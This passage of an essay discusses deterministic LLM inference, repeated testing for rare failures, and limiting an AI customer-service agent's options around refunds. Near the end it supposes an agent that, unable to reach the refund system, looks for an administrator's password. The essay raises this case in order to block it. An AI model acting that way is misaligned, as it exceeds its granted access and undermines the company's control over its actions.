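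Joshi and colleagues nevertheless argue strongly against making models deterministic. They say that a single fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty and rare failures, and makes it harder to explore different lines of reasoning. They are right about testing, because if a model makes a dangerous mistake on one run in 200, a tester needs about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

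But their objection applies to using only one answer, which the method from Thinking Machines Lab does not require. The method removes the differences due to rounding, and a developer can still draw many answers by using different seeds. The developer can then replay exactly the run that went wrong, which makes the fault much easier to investigate. The main drawback is that the method makes the model run more slowly.

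An agent can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model answers a question about refunds correctly on 90 per cent of runs, then at temperature zero it may give everyone who asks in those words either the right answer or the wrong one. A consistent wrong answer would harm more customers at first than an occasional one, but the company would probably notice it sooner and could fix it for everyone at once.

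The best place to reduce noise is just before an action that is hard to undo. A company could let its AI customer service agent vary the wording of its replies and draft several solutions, but have ordinary software calculate the refund from fixed rules. The agent could still use another database or call a person when a system fails. This is close to what Hollnagel and Leveson each recommend for variation in people's work.

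An agent's freedom to adjust also needs limits. If it cannot reach the refund system, it should not look for an administrator's password. The developer can list the alternatives the agent may use and block the rest. After any such change, the developer should repeat the runs in which a tool fails, because a rule meant to stop random variation may also have stopped the agent from asking for help.
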